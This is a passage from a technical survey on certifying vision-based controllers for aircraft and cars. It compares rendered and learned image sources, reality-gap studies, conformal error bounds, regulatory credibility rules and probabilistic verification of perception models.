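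The smoothed classifier needs views from all around the camera's current position. To get them, a robot must either compute them from a point cloud of the room, which requires knowing its own position, or physically move its camera. Hu and colleagues tested the second method with a camera on a robot arm, taking 10 randomly displaced pictures for each prediction. They counted a prediction as correct only if it was correct at all 10 positions tested within 1.25 centimetres or 2.5 degrees. Accuracy without smoothing was between 75% and 83%, and smoothing raised it by at most 3.5 percentage points, depending on the movement. They did not compute certificates for the robot arm experiment.

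### Noise on the pixels instead

In a second study, *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) added the noise to the pixels instead of shaking the camera, and covered the camera's movement with a fixed series of positions.

This works because each pixel keeps its colour until another point of the cloud takes over. They placed the positions closer together than the shortest distance over which this happens. At any camera position between two neighbours $i$ and $i+1$ in the series, every pixel then has its colour from one neighbour or the other, so the image $x$ satisfies

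$$\|x - x_i\|^2 + \|x - x_{i+1}\|^2 = \|x_i - x_{i+1}\|^2.$$

The smaller term on the left is at most half the total, so $x$ lies within $\|x_i - x_{i+1}\|/\sqrt2$ of one neighbour. If pixel smoothing certifies the same answer within a larger radius around every image in the series, that answer also holds at every position in between.

For a movement of 10 millimetres towards or away from the object, the method needed about 3,500 projected images, compared with 10,000 for the older camera-motion smoothing. Its certified accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 49.1% for the older method. The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" in the paper's abstract is the first figure as a percentage of the second. At 20 millimetres, the accuracies were 30.0% and 47.5%. The older method had reached 81.7% at 100 millimetres in its own paper, so the classifiers used here, which were trained for pixel noise, were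 evidently a poor match for it.

The saving is also smaller than it appears from the number of projected images. The condition requires a vote at every position in the series. If each vote takes 10,000 noisy copies, the classifier runs 35 million times per test image. Hu and colleagues count only projections because they consider those to take the most computation.

The advantage is that the robot needs the point cloud only for certification. When it uses the classifier, it only has to add noise to the picture it has just taken. The certificate still covers only rooms with a suitable point cloud. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simple projection may differ from a real camera's and that they did not validate the method in the real world.

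*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a workshop paper on a deterministic method, argues that probabilistic guarantees are insufficient for safety-critical systems because some certificates will be false. This objection is minor, since a few times more samples can make false certificates extremely rare. A more serious problem is that a robot may be unable to run the certified classifier. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* avoids both problems by using a formula that gives pixel values directly from the camera's pose, with linear bounds on the result. It is restricted to flat surfaces, because a homography describes how the view of a flat surface changes. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends work on camera movement from perception to a robot's actions.

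### What each source still contributes

Sampling uses only the images, so it doesn't matter whether a source sorts surfaces, divides by depth or contains a billion weights. Being able to inspect and bound a renderer's steps is therefore no advantage here. Its named parameters are still useful because they let people interpret both the sampling distribution and the certified radius. An airport engineer can dispute the claim that a third of scenes are rainy, or ask whether 10 centimetres of camera movement is enough. With a learned generator, the distribution depends on the training images and the random latent values. Nobody can say how much more common fog is at radius 5 than on a particular road, or adjust the limit for that road accordingly.

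Images sampled from the renderer also keep their correct labels. If a generator draws the view from a different position than the one requested, the test compares the network's output with the wrong answer, and taking more samples does not correct the error.

The generator keeps its learned variation. It also no longer has to be small, so sampling can use the largest generators available.

### Learned simulators for driving

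Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, describes one such generator, the Waymo World Model, which produces both camera images and lidar data. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, the adapted model can generate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

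Engineers can control the model by specifying how the car drives, by arranging the road and the other traffic, or by describing the time of day and the weather in words. They can also replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. Waymo says that reconstructions made of Gaussian splats break down when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, and that its own model stays realistic. A generator can fill in parts of the street that the cameras did not record, but those parts are guesses.

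According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses Genie 3 simulations to train its driving system on unusual situations and expects them to help it expand to more markets. Waymo also refers to "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but it doesn't state a limit on the failure rate or how often each kind of scene occurs in its tests.

Waymo reports that its driving system covers billions of miles in virtual worlds. By the calculation for 2,995 images, a billion independent miles without a crash would exclude a rate above three crashes per billion miles with 95% confidence, but only if those miles followed the distribution of real driving. Engineers request scenes with elephants and tornadoes because real driving almost never includes them. Such tests can reveal failures that would take decades to find on the road. To turn the results into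 a failure rate for the road, Waymo would also need to know how often each situation occurs there, which the model cannot provide.

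## How far each source lies from real images

A proof over a source's images applies to a real camera only as far as those images match the camera's. The two sets can differ in three ways, each with a different effect on the proof. A reader cannot detect any of these differences by checking the proof.

### Missing, impossible and mislabelled images

Let $R$ be the set of pairs $(s, x)$ such that the real camera can record image $x$ in state $s$, and let $G$ be the set of pairs that the source produces. If $G$ contains all of $R$, the guarantee proved for $G$ also holds for every pair in $R$.

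A missing image is a pair in $R$ but not in $G$, such as a snowy runway when the source never draws snow. The proof can succeed even if the network fails on every such image. An impossible image is a pair in $G$ but not in $R$. Such an image can make a proof fail needlessly but cannot make it unsafe. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, calls the corresponding mistakes in testing "false confidence" and "false alarms".

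A mislabelled image looks real but shows a different state from the one given to the source. Suppose a taxiing generator is given a position 2.0 metres left of the centreline but draws the view from 2.3 metres, and makes the same 30-centimetre error everywhere. For each position, it has added an impossible pair of state and image and left out a real one. A network that reads images correctly outputs 2.3 metres and fails a check with a 20-centimetre tolerance, so the error can block a proof about a good network. A network trained on the generator's images learns the error, outputs 2.0 metres and passes, so the error can also permit a proof about a network that will always be wrong by 30 centimetres on the real aircraft.

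A renderer computes each image from the state, so it mislabels images only if it has a bug or a wrong constant. If the real camera points one degree further right than the rendered one, every heading label is off by one degree. A renderer produces impossible images mainly when its parameter ranges don't account for how quantities depend on each other. Its main weakness is that it misses real images, because it leaves out whatever nobody modelled and draws the rest with slightly wrong colours and textures. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of driving-system testing at several companies, reports that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. Its participants judged a simulator by its purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing how a car plans its movements may be unsuitable for testing what the car perceives.

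A learned generator is prone to all three errors because it can omit rare kinds of image, produce artefacts at the edges of the latent range, and shift the line so that its labelled distance is wrong. However, a generator trained on photographs can learn its colours and textures from real scenes.

### The nearest image a generator can draw

Katz and colleagues measured how much their taxiing generators leave out. For each training image $o_i$, recorded in state $s_i$, they looked for the closest image that the generator can draw for that state:

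$$d_i = \min_{z \in Z}\ \|o_i - g(s_i, z)\|_2.$$

An ordinary search through the latent values could miss the best match and make the generator look worse than it is. Katz and colleagues therefore used a verifier, which can find the true minimum to a chosen tolerance, as it did for the steering angles. The share of training images with $d_i \le r$ is the generator's recall at distance $r$. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1.

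They compared two small generators in this way: the copy used in the proof, and one trained against the original GAN's discriminator without copying. The copy's distances were smaller and less spread out. Its worst match, for a state near the limit of the training range, showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The other generator's worst match lacked large parts of a centreline dash, because that generator drew only views between dashes. Such views are real, so checking its pictures one by one might not have revealed the omission, which shows up when one looks for a match to each training image.

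Recall detects missing images, and it also detects mislabelled ones because a perfect match drawn for a different state doesn't count. Like Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property, it cannot detect impossible images. Pixel distance also treats all errors alike, although a tilted edge line probably matters more to a steering network than equally large differences scattered over the grass.

Katz and colleagues also compared the taxiing network's responses to generated and X-Plane images. Its estimates of position and heading were about equally noisy on both, and simulated runs from nine starting positions looked similar with either. Nine runs are modest evidence, but unlike a pixel distance, they test the network's behaviour directly.

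### Errors on images held back from training

Measuring distances to training images may make a generator seem closer to real images than it is. Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on frames they had kept out of their own models' training. They used two measures, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical difference per pixel. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

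| Benchmark | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original type of GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small copy used in the proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Smallest new model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Largest new model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | New model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
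| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | New model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

On a scale of 0 to 255, the best taxiing model is typically wrong by 8 levels and the grey braking GAN by 47. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the braking GANs reproduce the scene's average brightness but not its structure.

The comparison is fairer in some rows than in others. The small taxiing copy was trained on the held-out frames and still did worse than the new models. In the colour braking test, however, the new model received the sun's altitude for each frame, while the GAN received no information about the light. The training images of both braking GANs are unpublished. If they showed different light or a different road, that difference caused part of the GANs' error.

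For the GANs, Akinwande and colleagues set every latent variable to the middle of its range instead of looking for the best match. The figures are therefore not the distances $d_i$ from the recall metric, and they may exaggerate what the taxiing GAN leaves out, since it might have drawn the dash in the right place with another latent value. For the grey braking GAN, this choice probably makes little difference, because the proofs about it cover hardly more than the middle image at each distance. The images in the benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues verified completely therefore typically differ from the simulator's frames by 47 levels per pixel, at least when the frames come from drives with the sun at many different heights.

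All of these frames come from simulators, X-Plane for taxiing and CARLA for braking. If $x$ is a photograph, $x_{\text{sim}}$ the simulator's image of the same situation and $x_{\text{gen}}$ the generator's, then

$$\|x - x_{\text{gen}}\| \;\le\; \|x - x_{\text{sim}}\| + \|x_{\text{sim}} - x_{\text{gen}}\|.$$

The table covers only the last term. Neither study measures the distance between the simulator's image and the photograph. A generator trained on simulator images has that gap in addition to its own error. Akinwande and colleagues list training on real camera data as a next step.

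### Padding the set

One way to cover real images that lie just outside the set is to enlarge it. Suppose that, for every state $s$ and every image $x$ that the camera can record there, the source can draw some image within a distance $r$ of $x$. Then $x = g(s,z) + e$ for some latent value $z$ and some difference $e$ of length at most $r$. A proof of

$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall z \in Z,\ \forall e \text{ with } \|e\| \le r:\quad \Phi\big(s,\ f(g(s,z)+e)\big)$$

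therefore covers $x$ as well. To include $e$, a verifier can widen the range of every pixel just before the image enters the network. But $e$ has an entry for every pixel, too many to divide into cells, so smaller cells do not remove the looseness that padding causes.

The argument needs a distance $r$ that holds for every image, but an RMSE is an average. Over 128 pixels, an RMSE of 0.032 corresponds to a typical distance of $0.032\sqrt{128} \approx 0.36$. That average alone would allow 13% of the frames to lie more than 1 away from their generated images, or 1% to lie more than 3.6 away. The largest distance among the 1,002 held-out taxiing frames would be a better choice for $r$. If later images came from the same distribution, the chance that the next one lies further away would be at most 1 in 1,003. But photographs don't come from X-Plane's distribution, and X-Plane itself might eventually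 produce an image beyond that distance.

Choosing a very large $r$ to be safe makes the property false. A distance of 3.6 lets 13 of the 128 pixels change from black to white, which is most of a row in an image 16 pixels wide. Such changes could erase part of a runway edge or draw a false one, and no network could steer correctly on all the resulting images. For the grey braking GAN, an RMSE of 0.1862 over 1,024 pixels gives a typical distance of 6.0, enough to change 35 pixels from black to white, which may well be more than a distant stopped car covers.

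Even a small $r$ can admit pixel noise that makes a network fail. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of such noise that made a taxiing network steer the aircraft off the runway. Padding admits this noise whether or not a camera would record it, so it covers missing images but also adds impossible ones. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated variation with pixel noise to future work.

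### Error limits for splat renderings

*QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each pixel in a Gaussian splat rendering its own error limit and measures the error against photographs. It starts from a splat scene trained on some of the photographs of a place and keeps that scene fixed. The error $e$ at a pixel is the difference between the rendered and photographed colour, averaged over the three colour channels. The method adds two numbers to each splat and blends them as the renderer blends colours. This gives two predictions for any pixel, the median error and the level that 90% of errors should stay below.

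On new photographs, these predictions were often too low. Xu and colleagues correct them using calibration photographs that played no part in the training. For each calibration pixel, they compute a score

$$k = \frac{e - q_{90}}{D},$$

where $q_{90}$ is the predicted 90% level and $D$ is the gap between the two predictions, or a small positive minimum if the gap is smaller. They sort the $n$ scores and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. Calling that score $c$, the corrected limit at any pixel is

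$$u = q_{90} + c\,D.$$

The correction is therefore larger where the errors are harder to predict. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses the same reasoning as the 1-in-1,003 chance above. If a new pixel's score is equally likely to take any place when sorted with the calibration scores, it exceeds $c$ at most 10% of the time.

The correction raised the share of test pixels within their limits from 69.6% to 89.6% on LLFF, a collection of eight scenes. On the nine scenes of Mip-NeRF 360, the share rose from 80.1% to 92.1%, with an average limit of 0.093, or 24 levels out of 255. On a third collection, it rose from 96.3% to 96.4%.

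This guarantee is much weaker than the padding argument requires. It holds for a pixel on average, not for every pixel in a view or for each view separately. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, about 1,000 pixels can exceed their limits, and they may all belong to one object, such as a cable that the reconstruction lacks. If one added up the risks of all 10,000 pixels, each pixel's limits would have to hold 99.9999% of the time to keep every pixel within its limits in 99% of images. Xu and colleagues cite another method, VSCP, that comes closer to what a proof needs because it covers a chosen share of the pixels in a view with a chosen probability.

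The guarantee also assumes that new pixels are statistically similar to the calibration pixels. That assumption fails if a drone flies to an unphotographed part of the scene or returns at dusk. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the calibration photographs separate from the training photographs isn't enough to justify it.

Within these restrictions, one could add the limits to the interval images that verifiers compute for moving cameras. Each limit $u$ applies to the average error over three channels, so a single channel may be wrong by up to $3u$. At the average limit of 0.093, the verifier would have to widen each colour range by 0.28 in both directions, and the bounds for detailed splat scenes are already loose.

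### The same network in simulation and in a real room

An image error matters only if it changes what the network does. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same two driving systems in a simulator and on a small real car. They built virtual copies of the car and two indoor tracks, using photographs of the real floors as textures. One system steers directly from camera images with a network trained on 50 real laps of the first track. The other finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

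The first room had an easy and a hard arrangement of obstacles. To separate the effect of the images from that of the car's motion, the researchers added two set-ups between simulation and reality. In one, the real car drove while its system received simulated images. In the other, the system received real sensor data with some objects drawn in. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

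| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated images | Real car, real images with drawn objects | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
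| Depth sensor, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator, with the same camera network, was wrong in both directions. On the hard course, the simulated car failed every time and the real car never did, so a proof over the simulated images could not have succeeded. In the second room, which was absent from the training data, the simulated car never failed, but the real car left the track every time. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator's visuals stayed the same and so did not show how different the new surroundings looked. A proof over those simulated images might have succeeded, but it would not have shown that the real car was safe in that room.

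The simulated car also moved incorrectly. On left turns, for example, its turning radius was 45% too small. Replacing it with the real car did not remove the false alarms on the hard course, but replacing the images did. For the depth-sensor system, the researchers reran the hard course with the true obstacle positions in place of the sensor's estimates. The typical distance between the simulated and real cars' paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25, and neither car failed in eight runs, so the earlier failures came from perception.

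These results come from only a few runs with a small car indoors. The camera network had trained only on real images, so the simulated ones were unfamiliar to it, and a network trained on both might have raised fewer false alarms. Still, the results show that a network's passing or failing in simulation can poorly predict whether it passes in reality, even on a carefully copied track.

Few comparisons connect images to outcomes in this way. In the 2026 survey, 132 of the 235 studies compare simulation directly with a matching real situation. Only 61 measure more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that reports only how similar the images look does not show how much of the difference a driving system would tolerate.

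### What people see in generated test images

Software testers also use generated images to look for errors in image classifiers, and they have checked how often people agree with the intended labels. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to judge images from five image-generating tools. Each tool altered an image with a known label, such as a handwritten 5, until the classifier gave a different answer. Two people then either named the class each altered image showed or said it showed nothing relevant. An image counted as valid if both could name a class, and as correctly labelled if the class was still the original one.

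Sinvad, a tool that changes the latent variables of a learned generator, produced images of house numbers that people accepted as valid 90% of the time. Only 9% of the valid images still showed the original digit, a 5, so most of the answers counted as classifier errors came from images in which the digit itself had changed. On handwritten digits, all the images were valid, and 58% kept their label.

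A programmed description of the image did not always do better. DeepJanus represents a digit as a drawing made of curves and moves the points that control them. On handwritten digits, all of its images were valid and 93% kept their label. On house numbers, 61% were valid and 9% of those kept their label. Its black-and-white drawings lacked the colours of real house numbers, and moving the control points can turn a 5 into another digit. A renderer guarantees correct labels only when the label is a scene parameter, as the aircraft's position is in the taxiing example, whereas no fixed rule links the shape of a curve to the digit people will read.

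In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of check with 364 people and three types of generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. For searches that took larger steps through the latent space, the table shows how many misclassified images both judges accepted as valid and also kept their label.

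| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

These rates don't apply to random draws, of which people rejected or misread only 4% in Fijalkow and Gupta's test. A search for misclassified images turns up the pictures whose correct label has changed, because a good classifier rightly gives a different answer for them. A verifier has to consider these pictures too, so a counterexample found in a latent set may show a wrong label rather than a fault in the network. Someone has to look at it before retraining the network.

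Automatic checks can replace only part of this work. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that reject images unlike the training data, and the results matched human judgments 78% of the time. Both programs accepted all of Sinvad's images based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The human judges agreed on ten of those images and rejected four of the ten. Both programs rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's images of house numbers, although people could read most of them.

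Stable Diffusion gave the best results on CIFAR-10 and pizza images. But Maryam and colleagues' version takes one to two seconds to generate an image and has 16,384 latent variables, compared with at most four in the taxiing and braking proofs.

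## What must be trusted, and what evidence supports it

A proof about a source's images applies to a real camera only under assumptions that the verifier does not check. For every source, the verification software must be correct, the network on the aircraft must be the one in the proof, and the aircraft must move as the equations of motion predict. The other assumptions depend on the source.

### What each source takes for granted

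For a taxiing aircraft, a proof that uses a renderer assumes that:

- The code computes what its documentation describes.
- Its approximations of light and of the camera's sensor are too small to change what the network does.
- The assets (the models and textures that make up the scene) match the real runway, including the width and spacing of the painted dashes.
- Real conditions stay within the parameter ranges. If the range of headings ends at 30 degrees, an aircraft that turns onto the runway at 35 is outside the proof.
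- The parameter list is complete, so nothing missing from it, such as snow, affects the network.

People can check each of the first four assumptions separately, but they have no such test for the fifth. For example, a programmer can check the renderer by comparing its images with hand calculations, and a surveyor can measure the paint.

A proof that uses a generator trained on photographs assumes that:

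- The photographs include every condition the proof is meant to cover.
- Their labels are accurate. Any error in the positioning system that supplied the labels goes into the generator.
- Training worked, so the generator can draw what the photographs show, and draws it for the right position.
- The cut-off for the latent variables removes artefacts without removing real kinds of image.
- The runway, camera and weather in use resemble those in the photographs.

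The generators in the taxiing and braking proofs learned from simulator images, so those proofs rely on most of the assumptions in both lists. Training on a simulator does make two of them easier to meet, because the labels come directly from the simulator's state and the simulator can supply any number of new images for measuring how well training worked.

### Reviewing an assumption and testing a sample

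Most of the renderer's assumptions concern particular quantities, so a reviewer can accept the focal length but reject the way rain is modeled. The generator's assumptions mostly depend on whether a sample of photographs represents the runway. Reviewers can test this statistically with new photographs, but the result may no longer hold if conditions change.

This contrast is less sharp in practice. Somebody has to measure the focal length, the camera mount's angle and the asphalt's brightness before a renderer can use them, and those measurements also become outdated, for example when the mount bends. Developers can make a generator partly reviewable, for example by including a latent variable for the sun's altitude or cataloguing the training photographs.

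Still, a known change takes less work to handle with a renderer than with a generator. Suppose the airport replaces its asphalt with concrete. With a renderer, an engineer can measure how much light the concrete reflects, change that parameter and the surface texture, and rerun the proof. With a generator, the team would have to photograph the new runway in all the light and weather that the first collection covered, then retrain the generator.

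Neither a parameter list nor a catalogue will reveal a change that nobody thought of. Comparing new photographs with the source's images might, and that check works for both renderers and learned generators.

### Credibility rules for simulators

Carmakers already use simulations as evidence of safety, so regulators have rules for judging them. The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) cover the credibility of simulation tools. The manufacturer must document the data and calibration behind each model, explain its modelling assumptions and known limitations, and list the scenarios used to validate the tool. It must also justify why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the test in question. The assessment then determines the conditions under which the tool can serve as evidence. Approval can't rest on simulation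 alone, because the authority must also conduct or witness physical tests.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, similarly assesses a simulation on factors such as verification, validation and the origin of its inputs.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules in March 2026. It added requirements for automated valet parking but did not change the part on simulation credibility.

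That part applies to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", which would include a learned generator, but its definitions don't mention machine learning. It requires that a model with random elements allow an exact rerun. A generator easily meets this requirement if someone records its latent values. CARLA would often fail it because its results vary so much between runs.

Other requirements are hard to apply to generators. These rules define verification as checking that a simulation correctly implements its conceptual and mathematical models. An engineer can compare a renderer's code with the projection formula, but there is no written formula to compare a generator's weights with. The nearest equivalent is the training objective, but a generator trained with a correctly implemented objective may still never draw the dashes of a centreline.

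The rules also define a model parameter as a value inferred from data collected in the real world. The weights of a generator trained on images from the X-Plane simulator don't meet this definition. Finally, the validation scenarios must be sufficient to show that the tool will perform the same way outside them. There is some reason to expect this of a renderer, because the same geometry applies at every camera position, but no comparable reason to trust a generator beyond its training images.

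International rules leave more to the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation relies more on in-service monitoring and a safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that the system is safe, than on fixed tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It requires credible testing methods, and S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* lists simulation among them. A manufacturer could presumably argue for a learned simulator in its safety case, but would have to decide what evidence makes it credible. Guidance on that evidence was still in draft in spring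 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Replacing the images with detection rates

Researchers can also leave the source out of the proof and measure directly how often the network is right. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for automatic braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and an object detector reports for each image whether it detects the obstacle. If it does, a controller chooses no, light or full braking; otherwise the car doesn't brake. The car has to stop more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

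The method has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. In each bin, count how often the detector finds the obstacle, and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate.
3. Widen each interval, because the rate can change within a bin.

The confidence level in the second step must hold for all bins together. With $n$ bins, giving each interval a confidence of $1-\alpha/n$ keeps the chance that any of them misses the true value to at most $\alpha$. For 95% confidence overall with 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75%. If the detector finds the obstacle in all 500 images from one bin, the interval for that bin's detection rate runs from 98.7% to 100%.

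For the third step, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression curve to the data from all bins, then extend each bin's interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes across that bin. In their first case study, a known formula stands in for the detector, and the detection rate falls from 62% at 30 metres to 50% at 35 metres. If the second step gives an interval of 53% to 59% for this bin, the third step widens it to about 41% to 71%, which contains every true rate in the bin but is much wider than necessary.

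The intervals then go into an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the car moves between a finite number of states with probabilities that may lie anywhere in given ranges. A program called PRISM finds the lowest and highest chance of a safe stop that the ranges allow. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the collected data,

$$P_{\min} \;\le\; P(\text{safe stop}) \;\le\; P_{\max}.$$

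The theorem assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their case studies and leave a theoretical treatment for later. The assumption could fail if, for example, glare blinded the detector only between 22 and 23 metres, because a smooth curve would miss such a narrow dip.

In the first case study, the car starts 50 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second. For every bin width tested, the computed range contained the safety rate found by simulation. Without the third step, the range contained that rate only when the bins were very narrow.

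The second case study used CARLA, with the detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 detection results on 500 drives at 6 metres per second. To estimate the true collision rate, they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. The system crashed in 330 runs, which puts the true rate between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The method's range was consistent with that rate at every bin width. A simpler method that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals was wrong at every width.

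Each drive supplied about 360 results, or roughly nine for every 5 metres of road. The confidence intervals treat these results as independent trials, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so the intervals may be too narrow.

The model also assumes that the chance of detection depends only on distance. Suppose a detector misses 10% of images. If the misses are independent, ten in a row happen once in ten billion attempts. If the detector always misses one car in ten because of its colour, ten misses in a row happen in a tenth of all approaches. An experiment with a single red car can't reveal this dependence on colour.

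The method doesn't require a renderer or generator, since CARLA only supplied the data. With photographs and measured distances instead, the guarantee would apply to a real car, provided the photographs represent the conditions in which people drive it.

### Checking the model in a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, which shares an author with the braking study, examines what happens when those conditions change. It treats an environment $E$ as a probability distribution over everything other than the vehicle's state that affects the images. The method builds a model in $E$, proves a property of it, then estimates whether the model still holds in a new environment $E'$.

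The first two steps resemble those of the braking method. The method divides the states into tiles and records how often the network returns each possible state estimate in each tile. Confidence intervals for these rates give another interval Markov decision process, from which PRISM computes a lower bound $1-\beta$ on the probability that a run meets the requirement.

The third step uses new estimates collected in $E'$. For each tile, the method starts by treating every possible set of rates as equally likely and updates this belief with the new counts. It then draws many random sets of rates from the updated belief. The share of draws that fall inside the old intervals is the tile's conformance confidence. If the whole model conforms with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the guarantee takes the form

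$$\Pr\big[\,P_{E'}(\text{requirement met}) \ge 1-\beta\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\gamma.$$

The inner probability concerns the outcomes of individual runs, and the outer probability is our confidence, after seeing the new data, that the old model describes the new environment.

In the first case study, a simulated agent moves across a square 12 units wide towards a target whose position it can only estimate. It must come within 2 units of the target in 100 steps without hitting two of the walls. The model has 576 tiles, each with 200 collected estimates. The verified chance of success ranges from 69% to 84%, depending on the starting point. The researchers added a constant bias to the estimates to imitate a new environment. They ran the agent 1,000 times for each data set. The table shows the unbiased data sets and three of the ten biased ones.

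| Bias in the estimates | Runs that succeeded | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 units | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 units | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 units | 2.5% | 0 |

All ten biased environments scored zero, so the check separated them all from the original environment. But these were easy cases, because a bias of 2.45 units is larger than the distance that counts as reaching the target. The study excluded smaller biases because it couldn't conclusively label those environments as inside or outside the model.

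The confidences in the table are also medians over the tiles, but the guarantee needs the rates in all tiles to lie within their intervals at once. The median could be 0.7 even if nearly half the tiles scored zero. The study uses the median because tiles with little new data score very low, and it describes the lowest score as the conservative alternative. Even the lowest score isn't strict enough, because the method updates each tile separately and the confidences multiply. With 576 tiles at 99% each, the joint confidence would be only 0.3%. The first step has a similar gap, since it adjusts its confidence level for the number of possible estimates in a tile but not for the number of tiles. The reported figures can therefore serve as a warning signal, but they can't replace $1-\gamma$ in the formula.

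Counting successes in the same runs gives a stronger result than the model does. In the unbiased environment, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs, which shows with 99% confidence that it succeeds at least 99.4% of the time. The corresponding lower limit from the model was 58%. The nested method would be more useful where letting the network steer is dangerous, because it needs only pairs of true and estimated states, which a team could record while a person drives.

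The lower limit also depends heavily on the size of the tiles. For the same task, it rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half as wide. (The main results for the smaller tiles are the 69% to 84% above, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.)

In the second case study, a small car has to build up momentum in a valley to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from a noisy picture. The model has 1,008 tiles with 100 pictures each. The verified chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 99.91% from both starting states that the study reports. In both, the car is already close to the goal, moving fast towards it, and needs only three or four more steps, so this figure doesn't cover the harder part of the task, building up momentum. The new pictures had the same level of noise as the original ones, so this case study didn't test a change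 of environment.

### The objection that the doubt has only moved

A sceptic could say that none of these methods removes any doubt, because they replace doubt about whether the network steers safely with doubt about whether the source matches the camera, or whether the sample matches the road. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* makes the related point that earlier work verified systems under assumptions that might not hold in use.

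The usual reply is that the proof turns a general doubt into specific claims that people can test without letting the network steer, which a direct test of its safety would require. An engineer can measure with an instrument whether the camera points within one degree of straight ahead. The claim that the generator can produce something close to every real image can be tested on individual photographs taken while a person steers.

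A claim about the source also doesn't involve the network, so if the source passes its tests, the same evidence can support proofs about the next version of the network, whereas failures have to be counted again after every retraining. This advantage disappears if the generator was adjusted to match one particular controller.

The reply is convincing for testable claims, but less convincing for the last item in each list. Nobody can test directly whether a parameter list is complete, and photographs taken this year can't show that next year's conditions will resemble them. Sometimes the new claim is harder to settle than the original question. Lambertenghi and colleagues, for example, needed only three real runs to see their camera-driven car fail in a room where the simulated car never did.

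Stating a claim explicitly is of little use until somebody tests it. Nobody has yet compared images from the generators in the taxiing and emergency-braking proofs with real photographs.
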